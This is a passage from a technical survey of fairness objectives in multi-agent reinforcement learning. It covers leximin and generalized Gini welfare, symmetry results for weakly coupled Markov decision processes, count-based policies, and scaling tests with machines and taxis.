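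Step-by-step leximin works better when the goal is equality between the parts of a single episode, such as the stretches of a path, as in Matsui's *Reinforcement Learning Considering Worst Case and Equality within Episodes*. Each step then adds an entry to a list instead of increasing existing ones, and adding the same entry to two lists never changes which one ranks higher. For example, adding a 4 to (0, 4) and (3, 3) gives (0, 4, 4) and (3, 3, 4), and the second list still ranks higher. If nothing is random, dynamic programming can therefore find the leximin-optimal path.

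Random transitions break this property for a learner that stores average sorted lists. A 50/50 gamble between (0, 10) and (4, 4) has the average sorted list (2, 7), the same as getting (2, 7) for certain. Inserting a 5 into every list changes the averages to (2, 4.5, 7.5) for the gamble and (2, 5, 7) for the certain outcome, so leximin no longer treats them as equal.

If the model is known and small enough, a planner can avoid these problems by treating each joint action as a single action and solving the exact linear programs for leximin, which gives the best central policy. If that policy randomises, splitting it among separate agents can still cause losses, as in the channel.

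### When agents look after themselves

All of these methods, except the selfish baselines, assume that agents follow the policy that training assigns to them. In the channel, a selfish agent has no reason to wait, because sending never earns it less than waiting. If both agents always send, every message collides. If only B always sends, A's best response under the GGF is to stop sending, since A's messages would only block B's, and B then gets all the reward. A welfare objective therefore doesn't protect cooperative agents from a selfish one.

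When the agents in the scheduling task were selfish, at least one of the four got nothing. Selfishness can also reduce the group's total. Selfish agents in the chase caught fewer targets than FEN agents, and selfish junctions caused longer waits than lights on a fixed cycle.

*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025) assumes that agents are selfish and tries to change their incentives. It studies games in which one agent, the leader, acts first and the others choose the response with the highest immediate reward. A mediator chooses the leader in each round and learns to maximise the smallest return. In the paper's version of the prisoner's dilemma, a leader who cooperates gets 2 and the follower gets 1, while a leader who defects gets 3 and the follower loses 2. The table shows what the payoffs imply for the worse-off of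 two players over a whole episode, which has four rounds in the first two games and two in the third.

| Game | Fair leaders | Selfish leaders taking turns | One selfish leader throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 6 | 2 | −8 |
| Chicken | 24 | 18 | 8 |
| Resource collection | 8 | 6 | 2 |

Taking turns makes the players' totals equal but still well below those under fair leaders. To narrow this gap, the mediator records what each agent has earned and rewards fair actions with leadership. Leading is profitable in these games, so a selfish agent may give up a little now to lead again later.

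This incentive disappears in the last round, when there are no later rounds to lead. Dodwadmath and Maghsudi found that agents whose mediator relied on the record alone learned to act fairly in every round except the last. The researchers therefore let the mediator threaten to transfer rewards between agents at the end. With this threat, the smallest return was as high as possible in chicken and close to that in the prisoner's dilemma, with two players and with four. The mediator also did best in the resource game when every leader was tempted to act selfishly, ahead of fixed leaders, turn-taking and voting.

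Dodwadmath and Maghsudi prove that the agents converge to the fairest joint policy if everyone knows the game, leading is always an advantage, and each agent has exactly one action in each state that maximises its chance of leading again. They describe the mediator's choice of leader as a minimal form of control, but in games with a known end the mediator must also be able to take rewards away from agents. These transfers can be as large as the biggest difference between two agents' rewards in the final round.

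## How cost grows with the number of beneficiaries

Each added beneficiary gives the fairness objective another return to rank, which takes little extra computation. If new beneficiaries have circumstances of their own, the decision process may also need more states, and these can make exact computation infeasible.

In the recurring example, adding beneficiaries adds relatively little computation because the service has a single state. With 100 beneficiaries, the assignment program would have 10,000 fairness constraints but still only one flow constraint. A crew that maintains 100 machines faces a much larger problem, because every machine wears out separately and the best decision depends on the condition of all of them.

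### Joint states

If each of n beneficiaries can be in any of S states, the whole process has Sⁿ joint states. With three states each, five beneficiaries give 243 joint states and 20 give about 3.5 billion. The exact linear program needs a flow constraint for each joint state.

According to Tu and colleagues, their program has n² + Sⁿ constraints and 2n + (n+1)·Sⁿ variables when the crew can replace one machine per period. The table applies these formulas to machines with three states.

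| Machines | Fairness constraints | Flow constraints | Variables |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 25 | 243 | 1,468 |
| 7 | 49 | 2,187 | 17,510 |
| 10 | 100 | 59,049 | 649,559 |
| 20 | 400 | 3.5 billion | 73 billion |

Ogryczak and Śliwiński judged in 2003 that a solver could already handle the fairness part directly for up to a few dozen criteria. The number of joint states becomes unmanageable well before the number of criteria gets that high.

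The number of joint actions can grow just as fast. A crew that can replace up to ten of 100 machines has about 19 trillion options each period. Similar growth limited the exact program in Zhang and Shah's factory tests.

### Identical beneficiaries

The machines affect each other only through the crew's limited time. Operations researchers call such a system a weakly coupled Markov decision process. Each beneficiary has its own states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and only resource limits, such as a maximum number of replacements per period, link the beneficiaries. The recurring service is a very simple case because it can attend to only one of A and B at a time.

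Tu and colleagues prove that the fairness problem becomes much simpler if the system is symmetric. Symmetry requires that all beneficiaries have the same states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards, and that the same action uses the same resources whoever receives it. Exchanging two beneficiaries' starting states must also leave the probability of the combined starting state unchanged.

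The theorem concerns permutation-invariant policies, whose decisions don't depend on how the beneficiaries are labelled. If such a policy replaces machine 1 with some probability when machine 1 is worn and machine 2 is new, it replaces machine 2 with the same probability when their conditions are reversed. Under the theorem, any permutation-invariant policy that maximises the average return also maximises the GGF, for every choice of nonincreasing weights that add up to 1.

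To prove this, we take any policy and permute the beneficiaries' names. Nothing in a symmetric system depends on the names, so the renamed policy yields the same returns in a different order. We then average the occupancy measures of all n! renamed policies. The result is a valid occupancy measure, so some stationary policy produces it, and this policy is permutation-invariant. Each beneficiary takes each position in the same number of renamed policies, so everyone's return under the invariant policy equals the average return across beneficiaries under the original one.

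The GGF is the smallest weighted sum over all assignments of the weights, while the average return is the mean of those sums. The GGF therefore never exceeds the average, and the two are equal when everyone gets the same return. If M is the highest achievable average return, no policy has a GGF above M. A permutation-invariant policy that achieves this average gives everyone exactly M, so its GGF is also M, the highest possible.

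Suppose the service had only two beneficiaries and gave whichever one it served a reward of 6 per period. The average return would be 3 under every policy, so maximising the average alone could lead the planner to serve only A. The permutation-invariant policy serves each beneficiary half the time, giving returns of (3, 3), which is optimal for every GGF and for leximin. In a symmetric system, the planner can therefore ignore the fairness weights and solve an ordinary problem with a single reward, as long as the solution treats the beneficiaries alike.

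The result also covers other welfare measures. Tu and colleagues (2026) require the measure to be concave and impartial, never to fall when a return rises, and to equal c when everyone gets c. The geometric mean qualifies if returns are positive. The number of beneficiaries above some threshold doesn't, because it is not concave. In the example, with a threshold of 5, serving only A lifts one beneficiary above it, while sharing lifts nobody.

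The 2026 paper adds a platform with its own state and reward, such as a taxi company that sets prices. The planner maximises the platform's return plus λ times the participants' welfare. In a symmetric system, the average participant's return can again replace the welfare measure. The requirement about equal returns matters more here because rescaling the welfare measure would change its weight relative to the platform's return.

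### Where the symmetry argument stops

The original service is not symmetric because a period of attention is worth more to A than to B. As a result, the policy with the highest average never serves B. Tu and colleagues leave beneficiaries who differ in this way to future work and suggest grouping them into a limited number of types.

The averaging argument seems to carry over to the members of each type. Averaging over all exchanges of their names gives them the same return, and this cannot lower the GGF score because the GGF is concave and impartial. The planner then only has to weigh one type against another. For each threshold, the deviational program can use one gap per type, multiplied by the number of members, instead of one per beneficiary.

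Unequal starts cause a different problem. Suppose two beneficiaries are identical except that one is permanently in a good state, where a period of service is worth 3, and the other is permanently in a bad state, where it is worth 1. If a fair coin decides who is in the good state, the system is symmetric, and applying the theorem means always serving whoever is in the good state. Each beneficiary then has an expected return of 1.5 before the coin toss, but after it one gets 3 and the other gets nothing.

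If the planner applies leximin after the toss, the service spends three quarters of its time on the beneficiary in the bad state, and both get 0.75. Whether the theorem's policy is fair therefore depends on whether the beneficiaries accept the coin toss as part of the agreement. This hardly matters when the beneficiaries are machines, but patients who are already ill may reasonably object to the toss.

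The same example shows that the theorem does not extend to the expected welfare of realised returns. Renaming the beneficiaries doesn't change how unequal each run is, so averaging over the names doesn't improve expected welfare. Always serving the beneficiary in the good state leaves someone with nothing in every run, while the leximin policy gives each beneficiary 0.75 on average, and close to that in each run if the discount factor is near 1.

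### Counting beneficiaries in each state

If it doesn't matter which beneficiary is which, the planner only has to track how many beneficiaries are in each state. With three machines and three possible conditions, there are 27 joint states but only ten sets of counts. For example, the set with one machine in each condition covers six joint states.

For n beneficiaries with S states each, the number of count states is the binomial coefficient C(n+S−1, S−1). With S=3 this is (n+1)(n+2)/2, which gives 21 count states for five beneficiaries, 231 for 20 and 5,151 for 100. The number of actions also falls, because the planner decides only how many machines to replace in each condition. For 100 machines, it falls from 19 trillion to at most 286.

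Counting helps most when each beneficiary has few states. With ten states each, 100 beneficiaries still have about four trillion count states. Counting also helps less when beneficiaries differ, because the planner has to keep separate counts for each type. The table shows the effect for 100 beneficiaries with three states each.

| Types | Members of each type | Count states |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 5,151 |
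| 2 | 50 | 1.8 million |
| 5 | 20 | 660 billion |
| 100 | 1 | 5 × 10⁴⁷ |

For seven identical machines, Tu and colleagues reduced the linear program to 36 constraints and 144 variables by counting how many machines were in each state. This cut the solving time from 138 seconds to 0.16. The whole computation still took 205 seconds because preparing the data took 204, and preparation time grew about twelvefold with each added machine.

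The slow preparation is probably avoidable. Preparation time grows as if the transition probabilities were still computed by summing over joint states, which is how the paper defines them. But machines in the same condition wear out independently, so the number that move to the next condition follows a binomial distribution, which the planner can calculate directly from the counts.

### A network of fixed size

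When the transition probabilities are unknown or there are too many count states, Tu and colleagues train a neural network. Its inputs are the proportion of beneficiaries in each state and the amount of each resource per beneficiary. Its outputs are a priority score for each state-action pair and the share of each resource to use. With three states, two actions and one resource, the network has four inputs and seven outputs, whether there are five beneficiaries or 500.

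The planner must still turn the scores into a plan that respects the resource limits. It repeatedly draws a state-action pair, with probability proportional to the pair's score. If enough resources remain, the planner assigns that action to one beneficiary in that state and subtracts the resources used. Otherwise, it removes the pair from later draws. It also removes a state once all its beneficiaries have an action. Suppose ten machines share one replacement and the first draw is "worn, replace". The crew replaces one worn machine, and any later draw of "replace" fails, so the other nine keep running.

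The number of draws grows roughly in proportion to the number of beneficiaries, which makes drawing the main bottleneck. In the 2026 version, the network first divides the beneficiaries in each state among categories of actions and then draws within each category. Tu and colleagues prove that the network can represent any deterministic plan the resources allow if every action has its own category. But more categories mean more outputs and more stages of drawing.

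Whittle's index policy from 1988 is the main baseline. It applies when each beneficiary has two actions, such as "replace" and "leave alone", and a single resource limit links the beneficiaries. A state's index is the payment for leaving a beneficiary alone that would make the two actions equally attractive. Each period, the crew attends to the machines with the highest indices. The planner can calculate the indices from one machine's process, so the number of machines affects only the comparison of indices. The policy aims for a high total return but is not always optimal. If it breaks ties at random, it is permutation-invariant, so by the theorem it is also a sensible policy for the GGF.

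### Tests with machines

The experiments used a discount factor of 0.95 and weights that halve from rank to rank. The table shows GGF scores for five machines with three conditions and one replacement per period. With exponential costs, running a machine in the worst condition costs more than replacing it, whereas with quadratic costs, replacing a machine always costs more than running it for another period.

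| Policy | Exponential costs | Quadratic costs |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimum | 13.77 | 15.91 |
| Count-based network, trained on two to five machines | 13.28 | 15.86 |
| Count-based network, trained on five machines only | 12.96 | 15.87 |
| Whittle index | 12.47 | 15.86 |
| Best immediate reward | 12.08 | 6.70 |
| Each machine in turn | 11.87 | 14.64 |
| Most worn machine first | 10.01 | 9.25 |
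| Random | 8.95 | 11.98 |

The Whittle policy was almost optimal with quadratic costs but 9 per cent below the optimum with exponential costs. With two machines and exponential costs, it was less than 1 per cent below the optimum. The network trained on several sizes did better than the one trained only on five machines, perhaps partly because it trained for 2,000 episodes, while the learning curves for single sizes cover 800.

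Replacing the machines in turn gives each the same share of the crew's time, but scores 14 per cent below the optimum when costs are exponential, because the crew follows the timetable even when another machine needs replacing more urgently. Dividing resources equally is therefore a poor substitute for optimising a welfare function over returns.

Tu and colleagues increased the number of machines from 10 to 100 and let the crew replace a tenth of them per period. The count-based network had a higher GGF than the Whittle policy at every size. A network trained on ten machines with one replacement per period did about as well on 20 to 100 machines as networks trained separately for each size. The time per episode grew linearly with the number of machines for both the network and the Whittle policy.

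These larger tests include no exact optimum, although one could be computed by tracking how many machines are in each state rather than the state of each machine. With 100 three-state machines and ten replacements, there are fewer than 1.5 million combinations of state counts and replacement counts, few enough for ordinary dynamic programming.

### Tests with taxis

In the 2026 paper, Tu and colleagues simulate 60 to 300 taxis in 15 zones of New York. A platform sets prices and sends idle taxis to passengers or other zones. The method again uses counts, with a network adapted to the map. The table shows the platform's return plus the drivers' GGF.

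| Taxis | Count-based network | Same, without the map structure | Best dispatch for each step, learned prices | Lowest-paid driver first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 420.6 | 384.7 | 353.8 | 259.6 |
| 180 | 597.0 | 469.5 | 475.0 | 307.8 |
| 300 | 602.1 | 457.7 | 503.1 | 317.8 |

Without the map structure, the standard deviation of results across training runs rose from 9 with 60 taxis to 41 with 300. The main method's time to generate an action rose only from 2.9 to 6.7 milliseconds, while solving a small linear program for the best immediate dispatch took 26 to 28 milliseconds. The rule that favours the lowest-paid driver used a fixed price, so its low score can't be attributed solely to favouring that driver.

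The scores depend mostly on the platform's revenue, so they measure fairness less than they seem to. The experiments give equal weight to the GGF, which is on the scale of a single driver's return, and to the platform's revenue, which comes from a fee on every trip. With 300 taxis, a fee of only 5 per cent would earn the platform about 16 times as much as the average driver earns before travel costs.

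A separate test with 10 to 60 taxis in four zones measured fairness between drivers. A count policy determines how many taxis make each trip but not which ones. If the platform chooses at random among taxis in the same situation, the policy stays permutation-invariant. Tu and colleagues compared random choice with always choosing the lowest-numbered taxis. The average scores were similar, but the GGF was clearly lower when the same taxis always came first, so a count policy leads to a fair outcome only if the taxis are also assigned to trips fairly.

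Even with random assignment, the GGF objective was slightly below the average-based one, for example 44.2 compared with 45.9 for 60 taxis. The two should be equal in a symmetric system, so the difference may come from measurement noise. Drivers with the same expected income have different average incomes over a limited number of simulated days, and the GGF gives the most weight to the lowest average.

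### Learning many returns at once

When the beneficiaries differ, a learning algorithm must estimate each return separately. With 100 beneficiaries, a GGF-PPO critic needs 100 outputs, and GGF-DQN needs 100 per action. This linear growth is manageable, but ranking so many uncertain estimates is harder.

Suppose all the true returns are equal and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ. If the weights halve from rank to rank, the GGF of the estimates is too low by an average of 0.19σ for two beneficiaries, 1.1σ for ten and 2.2σ for 100. The errors alone determine the ranking, and the beneficiary with the lowest estimate gets half of the total weight in the update.

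In a group of 100, halving weights give the best-off beneficiary 2⁻⁹⁹, or about 10⁻³⁰, of the weight of the worst-off. Single-precision arithmetic has about seven significant digits, so adding the gradients of anyone beyond about the 25th rank from the bottom usually doesn't change the total. The ten worst-off beneficiaries have 99.9 per cent of the weight. As long as the ranks stay the same, raising the lowest return by 1 would offset lowering each of the 90 highest by up to 512.

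A planner who chose these weights as a moderate compromise for three beneficiaries would therefore get something close to leximin for 100. The effect was already visible in the experiment with 16 computers, where the better-off half had almost no weight. The tests with 100 machines do not show whether the effect causes harm, because the machines are identical and the choice of weights doesn't affect the optimum.

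Other weight schedules decline more slowly. In their 2026 paper on sets of fair policies, Siddique and colleagues list regularised maximin as an option, which gives the worst off a weight of 1 and each other beneficiary a weight of ε. With ε = 0.01 and 100 beneficiaries, the other 99 together have almost as much weight as the worst off, so ε has to shrink as the group grows.

The table compares several schedules for 100 beneficiaries. The last column shows 1 divided by the sum of the squared weights. If the beneficiaries' gradient estimates have independent errors of equal size and the ranking is fixed, the weighted gradient is as noisy as a plain average over that many beneficiaries.

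| Weights | Share of the ten worst off | Last weight relative to first | Equivalent number in a plain average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for the worst off, 0.001 for the rest | 92% | 1/1,000 | 1.2 |
| Halving at every rank | 99.9% | 10⁻³⁰ | 3 |
| Halving at every tenth rank | 50% | 1/512 | 30 |
| Classic Gini weights | 19% | 1/199 | 75 |
| Equal | 10% | 1 | 100 |

If the weights halve at every rank, the equivalent number stays at about 3 however many beneficiaries there are. Halving them only from one tenth of the ranking to the next keeps a strong preference for the worst off while averaging out much more noise. It also needs only ten thresholds in the deviational program, and similarly broad weight levels greatly shortened solution times in Ogryczak and Śliwiński's later portfolio tests. But members of the same tenth have equal weights, so transfers between them do not raise the score.

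Experiments on weight schedules have been much smaller, such as the 2020 comparison by Siddique and colleagues with only two species.

### Groups and random samples

A planner can also reduce the number of returns by treating groups as the beneficiaries, as Michailidis and colleagues did with two to ten groups of city districts. *Group Fairness in Predict-Then-Optimize Settings for Restless Bandits* (Verma, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) studies fairness between groups when a limited resource, such as health workers' time, has to serve many people whose transition probabilities are unknown. Grouping makes estimates less noisy because each return averages over many members, but it also hides inequality within a group. A group in which half the members get 10 and the other half get nothing has the same average as one in which everyone gets 5.

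Grouping beneficiaries leaves fewer returns to rank, but it does not necessarily reduce the number of joint states. The planner can replace individual states with counts of how many members are in each state only if the members of a group behave alike, and a group defined by income or neighbourhood may contain very different people.

Another option is to draw two beneficiaries at random, with replacement, and take the lower of their expected returns. The average over all draws is exactly the GGF with the classic Gini weights, (2(n−i)+1)/n² for rank i, where rank 1 has the lowest return. The beneficiary at rank i has the lower return if both draws come from rank i or higher and at least one of them is i itself, which happens in (n−i+1)² − (n−i)² = 2(n−i)+1 of the n² possible pairs.

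When the objective is the average of the lowest expected return among randomly drawn beneficiaries, more draws put more weight on the worst off. With ten draws from 100 beneficiaries, the ten worst off have about 65 per cent of the weight. A learning algorithm could therefore update only a few beneficiaries at a time and still optimise a well-defined GGF. It must compare estimates of expected returns, because the lowest realised return in each sample would measure something else. Even then, errors in the estimates would lower the average minimum.

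### Bounds for unlike beneficiaries

If the beneficiaries differ too much for counting, the planner can still compute an upper bound on the best GGF without listing the joint states, by requiring the resource limits to hold only on average over time. Tu and colleagues trace such relaxations of weakly coupled processes to a 2003 thesis by Hawkins. These relaxations usually assume that the objective is a sum, but the bound also holds for a GGF because each beneficiary's return depends only on that beneficiary's own occupancy measure.

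Let qᵢ(s,a) be the discounted number of times that beneficiary i receives action a in state s. Each qᵢ has to satisfy the flow constraints of that beneficiary's own process, and a single constraint,

Σᵢ Σₛ Σₐ d(a)·qᵢ(s,a) ≤ b/(1−γ),

replaces the resource limit, where d(a) is the amount of the resource that action a uses and b is the amount available per period. Every real policy satisfies these conditions, so the GGF optimum of this program cannot be below that of the real problem. For 100 unlike beneficiaries with three states each, the program has 300 flow constraints, one resource constraint and 10,000 fairness constraints. The fairness objective is now the largest part of the program.

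The bound can be too high when several beneficiaries need the resource at once. Suppose two people each need help with probability 1/2 in every period, independently, and one helper can serve one of them. Helping someone in need is worth 1. On average one person needs help, so the relaxed program gives each of them 0.5 per period. But both sometimes need help at the same time, so the best equal return is 0.375. With 100 people and 50 helpers, the bound is still 0.5, but the achievable return is about 0.48 because random differences in demand largely cancel out.

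The minimax exchange provides a way to search for policies. When the weights on the beneficiaries are fixed, each beneficiary's reward is multiplied by a constant, so the problem remains a weakly coupled process with a single total reward. A planner could solve this problem with any good algorithm for such processes, adjust the weights, and repeat.

Learning the transition probabilities need not take a prohibitive number of samples either. In *Lyapunov-Based Sample Complexity Analysis for Weakly-Coupled MDPs*, Wu, Zurek and colleagues study beneficiaries that differ from one another, under long-run average rewards. Naive approaches need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of beneficiaries. Wu and colleagues instead estimate a model and give it to an efficient planning algorithm, and the number of samples they need to guarantee a policy within a known distance of the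 optimum grows only polynomially. Their guarantee is not for a GGF, and using their method inside the exchange would also require analyzing how the errors combine.

### How far each method has been tested

The last table lists what grows in each method as the number of beneficiaries n increases, and the largest n in the experiments covered so far. The portfolio and network-capacity problems are single decisions, so they test the fairness programs without any growth in the number of states. The two largest tests on decision processes, with 100 machines and 300 taxis, both involve identical beneficiaries. The deep learning experiments with non-identical beneficiaries include at most 16.

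| Method | What grows | How fast | Largest test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deviational program for the GGF | Fairness constraints | n² | 400 portfolio scenarios |
| Permutation program, constraints added as needed | Possible constraints | n!, though few usually matter | 300 portfolio scenarios |
| Leximin in stages, with dual multipliers | Linear programs | At most n | 120 pairs of network nodes |
| Program over joint states, Tu and colleagues | Flow constraints | Sⁿ | 7 machines |
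| Program over count states, Tu and colleagues | Flow constraints | About n^(S−1) for fixed S | 7 machines |
| Growing game, Zhang and Shah | Inner decision problem | Exponentially in the factory | 6 work cells |
| Covering of Lorenz-optimal policies | Policies and search time | Exponentially in the worst case | 3 beneficiaries |
| Reward-Aware Value Iteration | Vectors of past rewards | (T/α)ⁿ | 5 taxi queues |
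| Lorenz-conditioned networks | Target returns in the input | n | 10 groups |
| GGF-PPO and GGF-A2C | Critic outputs | n | 16 computers |
| ERAM and ARAM | Weights and estimated returns | n | 16 traffic lanes |
| SOTO, with full communication in training | Messages between agents | n² | 16 computers |
| Whittle index | Indices to compare | n | 100 machines |
| Count-based network, Tu and colleagues | Draws per decision | About n | 300 taxis |
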